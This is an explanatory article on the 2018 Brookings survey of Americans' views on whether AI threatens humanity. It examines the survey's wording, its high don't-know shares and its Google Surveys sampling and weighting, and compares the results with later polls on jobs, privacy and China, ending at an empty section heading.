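# The 2018 Brookings survey on whether Americans see AI as a threat to humanity

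## The May 2018 survey and its answer on AI as a threat

In May 2018, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, asked 1,535 adult internet users in the United States ten questions about artificial intelligence (AI). One question was whether AI is a threat to human beings. Of the respondents, 32 percent said it was, 24 percent said it was not, and 44 percent did not know or gave no answer.

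Pollsters had rarely asked Americans about the dangers of AI before this survey. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, lists 45 surveys in order of date, and this one is fourth. It was conducted four and a half years before ChatGPT was released. Herrera's *Study* (2018), an article about the survey in the Austin American-Statesman, included Amazon's Echo speaker and a new Amazon shop in Seattle among its examples of AI in daily life.

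### Who ran the survey, and with whom

Darrell West, a political scientist who had taught at Brown University, oversaw the survey. He was then vice president of Governance Studies at Brookings and director of its Center for Technology Innovation. Brookings' page *Darrell M. West* now lists him as a senior fellow. The survey ran online from May 9 to May 11, and Brookings published the results on its technology blog, TechTank, on May 21.

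Between those dates, on May 14, West launched a book on robots, AI and jobs. In his opening talk, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of Work* (2018), he called the effect on the workforce "the big question everyone wants answered". Robots taking over the world came up in a joke about a mechanical dog slipping on a banana peel. The survey has a similar balance, with one question in ten about danger to human beings and the rest about moods, jobs, privacy, daily life, regulation and national rivalry.

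Brookings found its respondents through Google Surveys, an online polling platform that put questions to people visiting certain websites. This gave it a non-probability sample, meaning that nobody knows each person's chance of being picked from the population being studied. *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the example of a survey open to every visitor to a website. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being picked, as when a pollster dials telephone numbers at random.

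Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Brookings weighted its sample by gender, age and region to match Census Bureau estimates of the population that uses the internet. Men made up 53.8 percent of respondents but only 47.9 percent of the target population, so a man's answer counted for a little less than a woman's. Even after weighting, a sample can differ from the population in ways that the weights do not address, as Brick and Bailey (2024) describe in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*.

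### The ten questions and the surveys that followed

Brookings listed its questions in this order:

1. how positive respondents were about AI
2. how optimistic they were about it
3. how worried they were about it
4. whether they expected AI to create jobs or reduce them
5. whether they expected it to increase or reduce personal privacy
6. whether it would make their day-to-day life easier or harder
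7. whether it represents a threat to human beings
8. whether government officials should regulate it
9. which country leads in AI
10. which country will lead in ten years

The seventh is the threat question.

The survey was an early one in a series. In a review of the year, Brookings (2018) described the series as launched by TechTank that year, with thousands of answers gathered through Google Surveys. West oversaw four more surveys between June and September:

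- **Robots** (June 4 to 6, 2,021 people): Brookings found that 52 percent thought it likely that robots would be able to do most human activities within 30 years.
- **Driverless cars** (July 8 to 10, 2,066 people): 21 percent told Brookings they were likely to ride in one, and 61 percent said they were unlikely to.
- **AI in war** (August 19 to 21, 2,000 people): Brookings found 30 percent in favor of developing AI for warfare and 39 percent against, but 45 percent in favor if adversaries were already doing it.
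- **Facial recognition** (September 23 to 27, 2,000 people): half of the respondents gave Brookings an unfavorable view of its use against theft in shops.

None of the four surveys repeated the threat question. According to Brookings' *Public Opinion Surveys on AI and Emerging Technologies*, the series later covered fake news, online shopping and manufacturing.

### The wording of the threat question

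Brookings asked respondents to complete the question "Do you think artificial intelligence represents a" with either "threat to human beings" or "no threat to human beings". It counted everyone else under "don't know or no answer".

The question didn't specify a time span, so someone who expected trouble within five years and someone who expected it in two centuries would both have picked "threat". It also didn't specify how severe or likely the harm had to be, so respondents who thought disaster was possible but very unlikely had to decide for themselves whether that counted as a threat.

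The kind of harm is also unspecified. A truck driver who expected to lose his job to a machine could reasonably answer "threat", and so could someone who feared human extinction or the misuse of AI by criminals or governments. The 32 percent would include all of these people, and the published figures offer no way to separate them, so it would be wrong to cite the result as the share of Americans who feared extinction in 2018.

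Brookings used slightly different wording in the body of its article, where it reported that 32 percent saw a threat "to humanity", which suggests the species as a whole. Respondents had read "human beings", which can just as well mean some people in particular.

Question order may also have affected how people understood the threat question. AAPOR notes that both wording and order can change poll results, and this question came directly after the ones on jobs, privacy and daily life. Someone who had just been thinking about layoffs may still have had them in mind when answering. Brookings reported no version with the threat question first, so it is impossible to tell whether the order had an effect or how large it was.

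The ten questions also don't define AI. By contrast, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a research center at Oxford. They explained the term, with examples, before asking whether people supported its development.

### What to do with the 44 percent

The don't-know share is the percentage who chose "don't know" or gave no answer. It was 44 percent for the threat question, the second-highest in the survey after the 53 percent for the question on daily life. The way Google Surveys reached people probably explains part of this high share. The category also combines people who considered the question and stayed undecided with people who skipped it.

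One way to handle the don't-know share is to remove it. The respondents who are left can be called opinion-holders, and among them the share who saw a threat was

32 / (32 + 24) = 0.57, or 57 percent.

(Brookings rounded its percentages, so the true value could be anywhere from about 56 to 58.)

Another way is to ask what would have happened if everybody had been forced to choose. Let *p* be the proportion of the don't-know group who would then have picked "threat". The total would be

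32 + 44 × *p* percent.

The total would have stayed at 32 percent if none of them had picked it and reached 76 percent if all of them had. For an overall majority to see a threat, more than 18/44 of them, or about 41 percent, would have had to pick it.

The survey does not show *p*, the share of undecided respondents who would have called AI a threat if they had to choose. The total would be 57 percent again if they had divided like everyone else, but people with no opinion on AI may well differ from people who have one. They may have heard less about it and had less reason for alarm, or they may have found an unfamiliar technology more threatening once they had to answer. The survey can therefore only place the total between 32 and 76 percent.

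A third of all respondents, give or take a percentage point, saw AI as a threat to humanity, as did most of those who had an opinion. Both shares come from the same answers, but the second leaves out respondents who had no opinion.

Only 24 percent of respondents said AI was not a threat, so the survey does not support the claim that two thirds see no threat. That claim wrongly counts all of the 68 percent who did not choose "threat" as having chosen the opposite. The claim that most Americans see a threat is also unsupported, because the 57 percent figure excludes people who gave no opinion and the survey covered only internet users.

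Brookings ran into this problem two months later, in its survey on driverless cars. It found that 21 percent of people were likely to ride in one, far below the 44 percent in a 2017 Pew Research Center poll, and pointed out that Pew had left out people who did not answer. If Brookings had done the same, its figure would have been 21 / (21 + 61), or 26 percent, and the gap between the polls would have shrunk from 23 points to 18. The AI Impacts list could cause similar confusion, because its entry for the May survey gives the 32 and 24 percent figures but leaves out the remaining 44 percent.

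### Worry, optimism and the threat answer

The three questions about mood came first. Forty-one percent of respondents were very or somewhat positive about AI, 41 percent were very or somewhat optimistic, and 39 percent were very or somewhat worried, including 12 percent who were very worried. The 32 percent who saw AI as a threat were fewer than those who were worried at all, but many more than those who were very worried.

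That ranking depends on the base, however, because the don't-know shares were so unequal:

| Answer | All respondents | Don't-know share | Opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat positive | 41% | 36% | 64% |
| Very or somewhat optimistic | 41% | 32% | 60% |
| Very or somewhat worried | 39% | 27% | 53% |
| AI is a threat to human beings | 32% | 44% | 57% |

More respondents said they were worried about AI than called it a threat, but among those who gave an opinion, the share who saw a threat was larger than the share who were worried. People found it easier to report a feeling about AI than to judge whether it endangers human beings, and those who did judge leaned toward "threat".

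A respondent could expect AI to improve medicine and still be uneasy about it. The totals alone do not show how many people were both optimistic and worried.

The scale for these questions is somewhat suspect. Respondents could say they were "very", "somewhat" or "not very" worried, so two of the three answers expressed worry and none let them say they were not worried at all. The questions on optimism and positivity used the same lopsided scale, which may be why all three results were so close together. When Brookings asked about robots in June, it offered two degrees of worry and two degrees of being unworried, and 17 percent were worried while 61 percent were not. (The text of the June article has 29 percent worried, but the answers listed below it add up to 17.) The fall from 39 percent to 17 percent is large for four weeks, though the scale does not explain all of it, because robots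 are a different subject from AI.

### Men and women, the young and the West

Thirty-five percent of men and 28 percent of women called AI a threat. This is surprising because other polls had found women more wary. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 44 percent of American women thought AI was unsafe, compared with 30 percent of men.

The seven-point gap between men and women may reflect a difference in readiness to answer more than a difference in fear. In the Brookings survey, men were also more likely to be very positive about AI (18 percent against 10) and very optimistic about it (16 against 9). Men would lead on both the favorable answers and the threat answer if more women had chosen "don't know". Suppose, for illustration, that 38 percent of men and 50 percent of women had no opinion on the threat question. With the survey's weights, that averages out to the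 44 percent Brookings reported. Among those with an opinion, 35/62 of the men and 28/50 of the women would then have seen a threat, which is 56 percent in both cases.

Brookings also reported higher threat figures among people aged 18 to 24 and among those living in the West, but gave no number for either group in its text. Only 8.8 percent of the sample, or about 135 respondents, were aged 18 to 24. Even in a random sample of that size, chance could easily move a figure by eight points in either direction. Young adults were also slightly more positive about AI than older people, so they too may have been more likely to have an opinion.

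By region, respondents in the West were the least optimistic and were among the groups more inclined to see a threat, but those in the Northeast were the most likely to be very worried, at 15 percent.

### Press coverage in 2018

Little of this reached newspaper readers, because the coverage was mostly about jobs and privacy. It followed Brookings's own headline, which named jobs, privacy and competition with China. *Americans Are More Worried That AI Will Hurt Jobs Than Help Them* (Chandra, 2018), which Bloomberg News ran the day Brookings published the survey, covered jobs first and then China, but did not mention the threat question. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reprinted the story a few days later.

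Herrera opened his article with machines that take jobs and steal privacy. He too left out the threat figure, although he reported that 39 percent were worried. He also quoted an AI expert from the think tank Singularity University, who thought there was no need to worry to the level the media portrayed. Industry Today's *AI Survey Finds Worries Over Jobs, Privacy, and China* (2018), a condensed version of Brookings' own article, kept the results on regulation as well but dropped the threat question. Brookings' research paper from that year, *Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data*, cited only the survey's results on privacy and jobs.

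At least one article was an exception. GoLocalProv, a local news site in Rhode Island, where West used to teach, published *Brookings Survey Finds Concern About AI Impact on Jobs*. The article also led with jobs and privacy, but it reprinted all ten questions with their results, including the 44 percent who had no opinion on whether AI was a threat.

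## How Google Surveys found and weighted the respondents

Google launched its polling platform in 2012 as Google Consumer Surveys. Researchers paid Google for each completed survey, and Google paid the websites where people answered. Brookings included a short note on its method and referred readers to a white paper, *How Google Surveys Works* (Google, 2018), which describes the system as of June 2018, a month after the AI survey.

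### From a web page to an answer

Google Surveys found respondents through a network of websites, which numbered more than 1,500 in 2018. When a visitor opened an article, a box with the first survey question blocked part of the text until the visitor answered. Google calls this a surveywall, by analogy with a paywall. Visitors could also skip the survey or do something else the website accepted, such as buying a subscription. News sites, including USA Today and the Gannett group's regional papers, accounted for 74 percent of completed surveys.

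This way of finding people avoids a problem with online panels, which tend to attract people who like taking surveys. However, most visitors refuse. Google reported that 25 percent of those who saw a survey answered at least its first question, and response rates were much lower for long surveys. The political scientists Santoso, Stein and Stevenson got a response rate of 6.4 percent for a ten-question survey in *Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys* (2016). Brookings did not publish a response rate, but at 6.4 percent, about 24,000 people would have had to see its first question to produce 1,535 completed surveys.

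Google also ran surveys through a phone app, Google Opinion Rewards. Users reported their age, gender and zip code when they signed up, and they earned 10 cents to $1 in store credit per survey. Brookings does not state whether it used the websites or the app. Herrera reported that respondents gave their gender, age and region, which would fit the app, though he may only have seen these traits in the published results. The websites seem more likely, because the studies Brookings cited to support the platform had tested the website network, and one of them found similarly high shares of "don't know" answers there.

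Google Surveys allowed at most ten questions. Brookings used all ten on AI, so it had no room for its own questions about age or gender, or for any about education or politics. Google also limited each question to 175 characters. The threat question used about 50, which left room for a time span but hardly for an explanation with examples like the one Zhang and Dafoe gave their respondents.

### Inferred age, gender and region

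Google guessed website visitors' age and gender from their browsing history, as it does for advertising, and their region from their IP address. It used these guesses, called inferred demographics, instead of asking visitors directly.

Pew Research Center (2012) checked Google's inferences about gender and age by asking people directly. The inferred gender was right for 75 percent of respondents. The inferred age group was right for about 44 percent, or 76 percent if a neighboring age group counts as right. Santoso and colleagues later got similar results.

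Many of these errors cancel out in the sample as a whole. When Pew asked respondents for their real age and gender, the totals were close to those for internet users in its telephone surveys. But the errors make groups look more alike than they are, because each group includes people who belong in another.

The gap between men and women on the threat question is an example. In Pew's test, 79 percent of the people Google took for men said they were men, and so did 28 percent of the people it took for women. Let *M* be the share of men who see AI as a threat and *W* the share of women. The results would then be

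- inferred men: 0.79*M* + 0.21*W*
- inferred women: 0.28*M* + 0.72*W*
- difference: 0.51 × (*M* − *W*).

The seven-point gap between men and women that Brookings reported would correspond to a real gap of about 14 points if Google's guesses were no better in 2018 than in 2012 and if the men it mistook for women thought about AI as other men did. Neither condition is certain, so 14 is a rough estimate. The result for young adults is even less reliable. About 65 percent of the people Google placed in the 18-to-24 group gave Pew an age in that range, so nearly 50 of the roughly 135 in the Brookings sample may have been older.

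### Quotas and raking

Google used quotas to decide who saw a survey. It divided internet users into small groups by age, gender and state, such as men aged 18 to 24 in Idaho, and took each group's target share from a 2015 Census Bureau survey on computer and internet use. As answers came in, the system compared the actual shares with the targets. If it had enough young men from Idaho but too few women aged 35 to 44 from Nebraska, it showed the survey to fewer of those men and more of those women.

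Samples often missed their quotas because the right people had to visit the right websites within a few days and agree to answer. In the May survey, the largest miss was on gender, with men overrepresented by 5.9 percentage points. In Brookings's survey on robots a month later, 29.6 percent of the sample came from the Northeast, compared with 18.0 percent of the target population.

Google corrected what remained by raking, which adjusts one trait at a time. The first step is to divide each group's target share by its share of the sample. With the figures that Brookings published for May, this gives:

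| Group | Sample | Target | Target ÷ sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 46.2% | 52.1% | 1.13 |
| Men | 53.8% | 47.9% | 0.89 |
| Aged 18–24 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 1.58 |
| Aged 25–34 | 14.9% | 19.4% | 1.30 |
| Aged 35–44 | 18.2% | 17.8% | 0.98 |
| Aged 45–54 | 20.8% | 18.3% | 0.88 |
| Aged 55–64 | 19.0% | 16.4% | 0.86 |
| Aged 65 and over | 18.2% | 14.2% | 0.78 |
| Northeast | 16.4% | 18.0% | 1.10 |
| Midwest | 25.0% | 22.0% | 0.88 |
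| South | 36.0% | 36.4% | 1.01 |
| West | 22.5% | 23.6% | 1.05 |

Google starts with gender, counting each woman's answer as 1.13 answers and each man's as 0.89. It then adjusts for age. The gender weights have already shifted the age shares a little, so the actual factor for the youngest group would not be exactly 1.58. After the adjustments for age and region, the gender shares no longer match their targets exactly, so Google starts again with gender. It repeats the cycle ten times, which brings the shares for all three traits close to their targets.

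Multiplying the factors gives a rough idea of the final weights. A 20-year-old woman in the Northeast would have counted as 1.96 people (1.13 × 1.58 × 1.10) and a 70-year-old man in the Midwest as 0.61 (0.89 × 0.78 × 0.88), so her answer would have had about three times the weight of his.

Weighting by gender had little effect on the threat result. Men's and women's answers differed by seven points, and the weights lowered the share of men by 5.9 points, so the total moved by about 0.4 of a point. The effect of the age weights is unknown because Brookings gave no threat figures by age in its text.

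Google did not weight by education, race or income, and it did not promise a balance between cities and rural areas within a state.

### The margin of error

For a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error on the threat figure would be

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 1,535) = 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, which gives a range of about 30 to 34 percent. Unequal weights would widen the margin slightly, to about 2.4 points.

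The weighted figures may also be based on fewer than 1,535 respondents, because Google excluded from its weighted results anyone whose age, gender or region it could not infer. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys*, Google engineer Sostek (2019) aimed for 1,500 completed responses per survey, but this rule left an average of about 1,100. Brookings does not state whether 1,535 is the number before or after these exclusions. If it is the number before, and a similar share was excluded, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points.

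Brookings published no margin of error, and Pew Research Center held that no meaningful one exists for this kind of sample. The formula for calculating it is meant for probability samples. On Google's platform, people entered the survey only if they visited one of the websites, encountered a surveywall and answered it, so people who never visited those websites had no chance of being included.

Google's reports included a "modeled margin of error", which shows how much the results would vary if Google repeated the same procedure many times. It leaves out any error that the procedure makes every time. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) gives the example of a survey with a 3-point margin whose method overstates the result by 10 points. That survey's estimates would usually be 7 to 13 points too high. Similarly, the Brookings survey's 2.3-point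 margin would cover random variation in who was sampled, but not how people who read news sites and agree to answer ten questions differ from other people.

### Tests of the platform's accuracy

Researchers can measure that second kind of error only by comparing the results with other data. From May to October 2012, Pew asked 48 questions of both Google's respondents and people it reached by telephone. The median gap between the two groups' results was 3 percentage points, but the mean was 6 because several gaps were between 10 and 21 points. For instance, 59 percent of Google's respondents favored same-sex marriage, compared with 48 percent of those reached by telephone.

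A gap between the telephone and Google results does not show which method was wrong. In the telephone survey, 34 percent of internet users said they had contacted a public official in the past year, compared with 18 percent in the Google survey. The Census Bureau's figure for the general public was 10 percent, so the Google result was probably more accurate.

Brookings cited this test in its note on method and quoted the median gap of about three points, but did not mention the mean or the large gaps. Pew tested an early version of the platform, which used about 80 websites and asked each person only one or two questions, so the results may not apply to a ten-question survey. Pew also calculated the gaps after adjusting for differences in how the two surveys handled "don't know". The median therefore doesn't show how accurate a "don't know" share is, and "don't know" had the largest share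 of answers to the threat question.

Google's own later test had less favorable results. In August 2018, three months after the AI survey, Sostek surveyed about 3,000 people per topic on facts such as their income, whether they used tablets and whether they had voted. She compared their answers with 21 trusted figures from other sources. The average error after weighting was 8.7 points. Weighting by age, gender and region had reduced it by only 2 percent of its original size, so nearly all of the error had other causes.

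This was partly because of who answered. People with college or postgraduate degrees were overrepresented by 11 to 17 percentage points and white respondents by 10, while Black respondents were underrepresented by 8. The sample was also wealthier than the population and more active in politics and civic life. Fewer of Google's respondents than expected used social networks or sent text messages, so the sample was not made up of technology enthusiasts, a possible concern with an online survey about AI.

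Adding education, race and voter registration to the weights cut the average error by 10 percent but made the results worse on four of the six topics. Other online polls had similar accuracy problems. Sostek put the comparable error at 8.3 points for three commercial panels that Pew had tested, and Santoso and colleagues saw no reason to think Google's samples were more or less representative than other non-probability samples.

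An error of 8.7 points on the threat question would put the true figure at about 23 or 41 percent instead of 32. This is only a rough guide, because Sostek tested facts rather than opinions and errors varied widely by topic, but 8.7 points is still a better guide than the 2.3 points from the formula.

In support of the platform, Brookings also cited the polling analyst Nate Silver, who had ranked it second for accuracy in the 2012 presidential election, and Santoso and colleagues, who called it "a useful platform for survey experimentalists". Survey experimentalists give two random groups different versions of a question and compare the answers. This can work well even with an unrepresentative sample, because both groups are unrepresentative in the same way. But Brookings used the platform to estimate what share of the population held a view, and an unrepresentative sample does matter for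 that.

### Why so many people answered "don't know"

People who meet a surveywall want to read the article behind it. Google acknowledged that they "do not necessarily want to answer a survey", and choosing "don't know" lets them through quickly without thinking. Google's staff also encouraged such answers. They checked every survey before it ran and commonly asked researchers to add an option like "No Answer" to yes-or-no questions, so that people would not have to choose between two answers that didn't suit them. According to the white paper, respondents may take this option as an "easy out". A telephone interviewer can leave the option unmentioned and ask a follow-up question when someone hesitates.

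Respondents on the websites had to choose an answer to each question or abandon the survey. "Don't know or no answer" was therefore probably a single option that people clicked, whether they were undecided or in a hurry.

Pew's 2012 test shows how much a "not sure" option matters. After the Supreme Court upheld most of the 2010 health care law, Google's respondents could at first only approve or disapprove of the law, and 38 percent approved while 62 percent disapproved. When Pew asked again in July with a "not sure" option, 30 percent chose it. Approval fell by 5 points, to 33 percent, while disapproval fell by 25 points, to 37 percent. On the telephone, where the option wasn't offered, 9 percent volunteered that they didn't know.

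These were different respondents on different days, and opinion may have changed in between. Still, most unsure people seem to have picked "disapprove" when they had to choose. The undecided respondents in the Brookings survey may also have leaned to one side.

Questions on Google Surveys normally drew many "don't know" answers. Santoso and colleagues asked about welfare spending, immigration, a woman as president and a hypothetical epidemic, and between 25 and 42 percent of those who responded chose "don't know". They put the typical rate in other web surveys at 8.2 percent. In the Brookings survey, the "don't know" share was between 25 and 42 percent on eight of the ten questions, all except the threat question and the one on daily life.

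The platform cannot fully explain the don't-know answers. The same people answered all ten questions under the same conditions, yet only 27 percent had no answer when Brookings asked how worried they were. West's survey on driverless cars also used Google Surveys and had ten questions, but its don't-know shares averaged 21 percent, compared with 37 percent in the AI survey. AI was harder to have an opinion about than driverless cars, which most people can picture, and the question about whether AI threatens human beings was harder than most of the others.

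Some people who did choose an answer weren't paying attention either. When Santoso and colleagues asked respondents to name the subject of the question they had just answered, only about 75 percent got it right. Those who got it wrong had spent an average of 4 seconds on that question, compared with almost 9 for those who got it right. If some of the Brookings respondents clicked "threat" or "no threat" at random, they would have narrowed the gap between the percentages for those two answers.

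Pew's driverless-car poll and West's differ by 23 points, and the "don't know" answers that Pew left out explain only about 5 of them. The Brookings Institution's *Brookings survey finds only 21 percent willing to ride* (2018) suggested another cause, recent deaths in accidents with self-driving cars, and the platform or the wording may also have contributed. Two polls that used other methods came much closer to West's 21 percent. Gallup and Northeastern University had found in a mail survey that 25 percent were likely to ride in such a car, and Reuters/Ipsos had found that 27 percent were comfortable with it.

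### Google's donation and the end of the service

Google, which develops AI and so had an interest in how the public saw it, donated the use of the platform to Brookings. Brookings disclosed the donation and stated that the questions and findings were "solely those of the researchers" and not influenced by any donation. Google's staff would have seen the questions in their routine check, but there is no sign that they made any substantive changes. The donation was also small. At $3 per completed response, the highest price in 2018 for a survey without screening questions, 1,535 responses would have cost about $4,600.

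Google closed the service on November 1, 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and stopped placing new surveys on websites on December 1. It kept only the phone app, so pollsters cannot ask the same kind of sample the threat question again to see whether opinion has changed. Google had also let researchers download each respondent's answers, but it ended that too. Unless Brookings kept a copy, nobody can find out how many men and women chose "don't know" on the threat question, or whether the people who saw a threat were the same ones who said they were worried.

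## What respondents said about jobs, privacy and China, and what later polls found

Since the Brookings survey, several pollsters have asked similar questions about jobs, privacy and China. Most of their polls had far fewer "don't know" answers, partly because they recruited respondents differently. Fewer "don't know" answers can raise the percentages for all the other answers, so a fair comparison also needs the percentages among only those respondents who gave an opinion.

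### Jobs

In 2018, 38 percent of respondents told Brookings they expected AI to reduce jobs. Thirteen percent expected no effect, 12 percent expected AI to create jobs, and 37 percent didn't know or gave no answer.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026 about what AI would lead to in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent answered "fewer jobs", 10 percent thought AI would not make much difference, 5 percent answered "more jobs", and 14 percent were not sure. In August 2024, 64 percent had answered "fewer jobs".

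The share expecting job losses was therefore 33 points higher in 2026 than in 2018. Among opinion-holders, the figures are

- 2018: 38 / (38 + 13 + 12) = 60 percent
- 2026: 71 / (71 + 10 + 5) = 83 percent.

That is a rise of 22 points before rounding, so about two thirds of the difference remains. The other third arises because fewer people had no opinion.

This calculation assumes that the undecided respondents of 2018 would have split the same way as those who gave an opinion. If more of them leaned toward job losses, the real change was smaller. But for the 2018 total to reach 71 percent, 89 percent of the undecided (33 of 37 percentage points) would have had to expect losses, which is unlikely. The share expecting more jobs also fell, from 12 to 5 percent. Undecided people making up their minds cannot explain that drop, because they could only have added to this group.

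The wording differed in ways that could have shifted the results in opposite directions. Pew's 20-year span left plenty of time for job losses, which may have raised its figure, while Brookings set no time span. But someone who expected AI to destroy only a few jobs could tell Pew that it would "not make much difference". The nearest option in the Brookings survey was "no effect", so the same person would probably have chosen "reduce jobs". Pew's sample also represents all US adults, some of whom answered by telephone, whereas Brookings reached only internet users.

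Results from other pollsters give an idea of how much such differences matter. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 adults and compares some results with those from a year earlier. In February, YouGov (2026) asked members of its online panel about the number of jobs available in the United States. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) describes an April Fox News poll that asked registered voters whether AI helps or hurts job creation.

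| Poll | Fewer jobs, or hurts | Little or no difference | More jobs, or helps | No opinion | Fewer jobs, among opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, May 2018 | 38% | 13% | 12% | 37% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 64% | 14% | 5% | 16% | 77% |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 56% | 24% | 13% | 7% | 60% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | 63% | 12% | 7% | 18% | 77% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 70% | 18% | 7% | 5% | 74% |
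| Fox News, April 2026 | 56% | 21% | 21% | 2% | 57% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 71% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 83% |

(For Quinnipiac, YouGov and Fox News, the no-opinion figure is what remains after the other answers.)

Among respondents who gave an opinion, the four polls from 2026 range from 57 to 83 percent. That spread is wider than the gap between Brookings and Pew, so the gap could come largely from differences in polling method. Quinnipiac's April 2025 result even matches the 2018 figure of 60 percent.

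Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of change. The share expecting fewer jobs rose 7 points in two years in Pew's polls and 14 points in 11 months in Quinnipiac's. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025 and 75 percent before that. YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, but that is a short period. Americans have clearly become more pessimistic about jobs since 2024 or 2025. It is much less certain that they did between 2018 and 2024, because the answer depends on which pollster's figures are compared with Brookings's.

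Much of the recent change is among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 73 percent of people under 30 expect fewer jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. Gallup's figure for the same age group rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. In the 2018 Brookings survey, people aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 43 percent.

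In its 2018 paper on internet searches, Brookings wrote that 38 percent of respondents "fear" AI will cut the number of jobs, but the survey had asked only what they expected. People can expect job losses without fearing them. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70 percent of adults thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of those with a job were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and 48 percent were not concerned at all.

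### Privacy

The privacy question had the most one-sided answers in the survey. Forty-nine percent of respondents expected AI to reduce personal privacy, 5 percent expected it to increase privacy, 12 percent expected no effect, and 34 percent had no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 74 percent expected less privacy. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly ten to one on privacy and about three to one on jobs.

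Brookings asked its question about privacy a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica affair. Cambridge Analytica, a data analysis firm, had used a Facebook app to gather data on the app's users and on their friends, who had not consented. The story broke in late March 2018, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress in April. In its study of Google searches, Brookings found that interest in privacy had been steady for most of a year until the scandal. Some respondents may therefore have been thinking of Facebook when they answered a question about AI.

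But the scandal is probably not the main reason for the result, because Americans were just as pessimistic about privacy eight years later. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Seventy-one percent thought increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, 3 percent thought it would make it more secure, 10 percent expected little difference, and 16 percent were not sure. In the April poll that Balara describes, 63 percent of voters thought AI hurts people's privacy, 13 percent thought it helps, and 23 percent saw no difference.

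Among people with an opinion, 74 percent were pessimistic in 2018, compared with 85 percent in Pew's survey and 64 percent in the Fox News poll. The questions differed somewhat. Pew asked about the security of personal information, and a person can trust a company to protect data from thieves but dislike how much it collects. Fox News asked whether AI helps or hurts, which respondents could answer by judging the present as much as by predicting the future. With one later result higher and the other lower, there is no good evidence that Americans have become more pessimistic about privacy since 2018.

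### China and the other leading countries

Brookings asked which country leads in AI and which will lead in ten years. It offered the same six choices both times, in random order:

| | Leads in 2018 | Will lead in ten years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| Japan | 19% | 14% | −5 |
| China | 15% | 20% | +5 |
| South Korea | 4% | 3% | −1 |
| Russia | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Europe | 2% | 3% | +1 |
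| Don't know or no answer | 35% | 35% | 0 |

In its headline, Brookings described these results as "concern U.S. will fall behind China". But the questions were about expectations, and someone can expect China to lead without being concerned about it. Respondents as a whole also didn't expect the United States to lose ground, because its share was 21 percent both times. China's gain of five points matches Japan's loss, so the simplest reading is that some people who thought Japan was ahead in 2018 expected China to overtake it. But the totals would be the same if, for example, some people had switched from the United States to China and equally many had switched from Japan to the United States.

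The phrase "fall behind," which implies that the United States was ahead, also doesn't match what many respondents believed. In 2018, 44 percent named another country as the leader in AI, about twice as many as named the United States. In its article, Brookings mentioned "concerns" about China without attributing them to respondents, and cited China's commitment of $150 billion to becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

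To measure concern, a pollster would have to ask whether American leadership matters to people, as Pew did in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent thought it somewhat important, and 22 percent thought it not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

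In three polls from May and June 2026, pollsters also asked Americans which country is ahead, and the results differed. In Pew's poll, three times as many people named China as named the United States. Napolitan News Service (2026) found registered voters evenly divided over which country leads in AI research and development. Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for the third poll. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports that 51 percent of its American respondents put their own country ahead and 24 percent put China ahead. The remaining 25 percent answered "don't know", according to Futurism.

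| Poll | United States | China | About equal | Not sure | US share of those who chose either country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, May 2018 | 21% | 15% | not offered | 35% | 58% |
| Napolitan News Service, May 2026 | 32% | 33% | 17% | 18% | 49% |
| Public First, June 2026 | 51% | 24% | none reported | 25% | 68% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 12% | 36% | 18% | 33% | 25% |

The polls disagree even when people who called the two countries equal, an option Pew and Napolitan offered, are excluded. Among respondents who picked one country, the share choosing the United States ranges from 25 to 68 percent. The wording varied a little, from "developing" AI in Pew's question to "capability and innovation" in accounts of Public First's. Napolitan's respondents had also just answered 11 other questions about China, including whether it is an enemy and whether it has the stronger economy.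 These differences seem unlikely to produce a 43-point gap, and the published results do not explain it.

The 2018 figure of 58 percent falls inside this range, so the polls don't show whether Americans have gained or lost confidence in their country's position. The comparison is also rough, because 19 percent of Brookings's respondents chose Japan, which was not an option in the Pew and Napolitan polls. Uncertainty about who is ahead has barely changed, with one third of Pew's respondents not sure and 35 percent of Brookings's giving no answer. On jobs, the share who were unsure or gave no answer fell by more than half.

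The ten-year period in the Brookings question ends in May 2028. In April 2026, Stanford University researchers found that the American lead over China in AI had almost disappeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026).

### Daily life and regulation

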